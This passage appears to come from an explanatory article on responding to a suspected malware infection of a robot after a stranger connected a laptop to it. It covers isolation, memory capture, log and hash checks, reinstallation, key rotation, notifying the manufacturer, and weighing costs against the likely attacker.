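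Next, the owner should isolate the robot by unplugging its data cables and blocking it at the Wi-Fi router, rather than by changing the robot's own settings, which malware could change back. The robot's Bluetooth and its own Wi-Fi network may still be on, so the owner should keep other robots and laptops out of range. Malware might detect the lost connection and delete itself, but leaving the robot connected risks infecting other machines.

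The owner then has to decide whether to save the contents of memory, which disappear when the power goes off. At 100 MB a second, copying the 16 GB in PC2 takes 160 seconds. But malware with root access can falsify the data the copying program reads, and customers don't have full access to PC1.

Saving a copy of the robot's memory is worthwhile if the motors have no power, somebody has the right tools ready, and the owner needs to know what happened, perhaps to protect other robots or to help the police. An owner who only wants a clean robot can skip it. A normal shutdown might give malware time to remove its traces. Disconnecting the battery once the robot is lying down prevents this, though it can damage files that a program is writing.

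#### Logs, software and passwords

Before restarting the robot, an engineer should copy its storage without using its operating system. The logs may show when the Ethernet link came up, what network address the laptop used, whether anyone logged in and which services restarted. Malware with root access can edit logs on the robot, so copies on a central server are better evidence. A login from the laptop during those two minutes would be a strong sign of an attack, but finding no login would be weak evidence against one, because Laflamme's attack didn't require it.

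The engineer can also check the hashes and any attestation reports. A change that no update explains is a good reason to treat the robot as infected.

Reinstalling the software is often sensible even if these checks find nothing. If, for example, reinstalling costs €500 in staff time and an undetected infection would cost €50,000, it is worth doing when the chance of an infection that reinstalling would remove is above 1 per cent (500 ÷ 50,000). Few owners could confidently put the chance below that after a stranger had connected a laptop to a robot with a known flaw.

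The reinstallation has to cover both computers, as well as the weights and settings, and it should be done from a trusted copy with a clean maintenance computer. A reset button in the robot's own menu is less reliable, because an infected operating system could report a reset without performing it. If the owner has no installation files for PC1, the manufacturer or dealer may have to do the work. The owner should also install any available fix and cover the port, or the same person could infect the robot again.

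Reinstalling doesn't help if the laptop copied passwords or keys. The owner should immediately use another computer to cancel the robot's access to cloud services, AI models and the office network. The owner should put new passwords and keys on the robot only after reinstalling, or malware could read them too. Other robots with the same password also need a new one.

#### The laptop and the manufacturer

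An engineer should examine a copy of the laptop's drive on an isolated computer, looking for saved robot logins and programs written for that model of robot. A clean drive doesn't prove that nothing happened, because the person could have started the laptop from a USB stick. If the same malware is on both machines, the robot may have infected the laptop. A company can usually examine a laptop it owns, but it would probably need permission or help from the police to examine a stranger's.

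The owner should also tell the robot's manufacturer, which has the reporting duty under the Act. According to Mondaq, a manufacturer can become aware of an incident through a customer's report. Its 24 hours to report begin once it is reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred, so an unexplained cable alone probably wouldn't be enough.

#### When is a new board justified?

Replacing the main board makes sense if an engineer finds altered firmware and can't rewrite it, or if the robot fails the same check again after a clean reinstallation. It may also be justified if somebody had the case open. In the earlier example, a new board at €5,000 would be worth buying only if there were more than a 10 per cent chance that malware had survived the reinstallation on the old board. After a two-minute connection with the case closed, the chance is probably much lower. A new board also wouldn't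 change the firmware in the cameras and motor controllers.

### How the likely attacker changes the answer

If a careless colleague made the connection, the main question is whether their laptop was already infected. The owner can ask the colleague what they were doing and examine the laptop with their help. If it was an ordinary Windows laptop with no sign of malware, and the robot's logs and hashes look normal, changing the passwords may be enough, but a developer's Ubuntu laptop is more of a concern.

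A thief probably wants something to sell, such as the weights, customers' data or a way into the company's network. If so, cancelling any stolen keys is more urgent than looking for hidden firmware. But some thieves are skilled, and PLCnext, a help site for industrial controllers, describes attackers at level 3 of IEC 62443 as experts who use targeted methods for profit. They might leave malware behind to demand a ransom, so the owner should also reinstall the software and check any other robots on the same network.

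At level 4, PLCnext lists government organisations that pursue specific targets regardless of cost. A state service could have spent months preparing on an identical robot, and might be able to put malware in firmware that the owner can't inspect. If the robot works in a weapons laboratory and an infection would cost €5 million, the probability of infection that justifies buying a €5,000 board falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Because the robot's other chips could also contain malware, the owner might do better to retire the whole robot and keep it as evidence for the national cybersecurity agency.

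The camera recording is unlikely to show what kind of attacker it was, so the owner has to judge from what the robot could access and who would want that access. If a state service is a realistic possibility, the owner should also review earlier recordings, because the service may have visited before the two minutes caught on camera.
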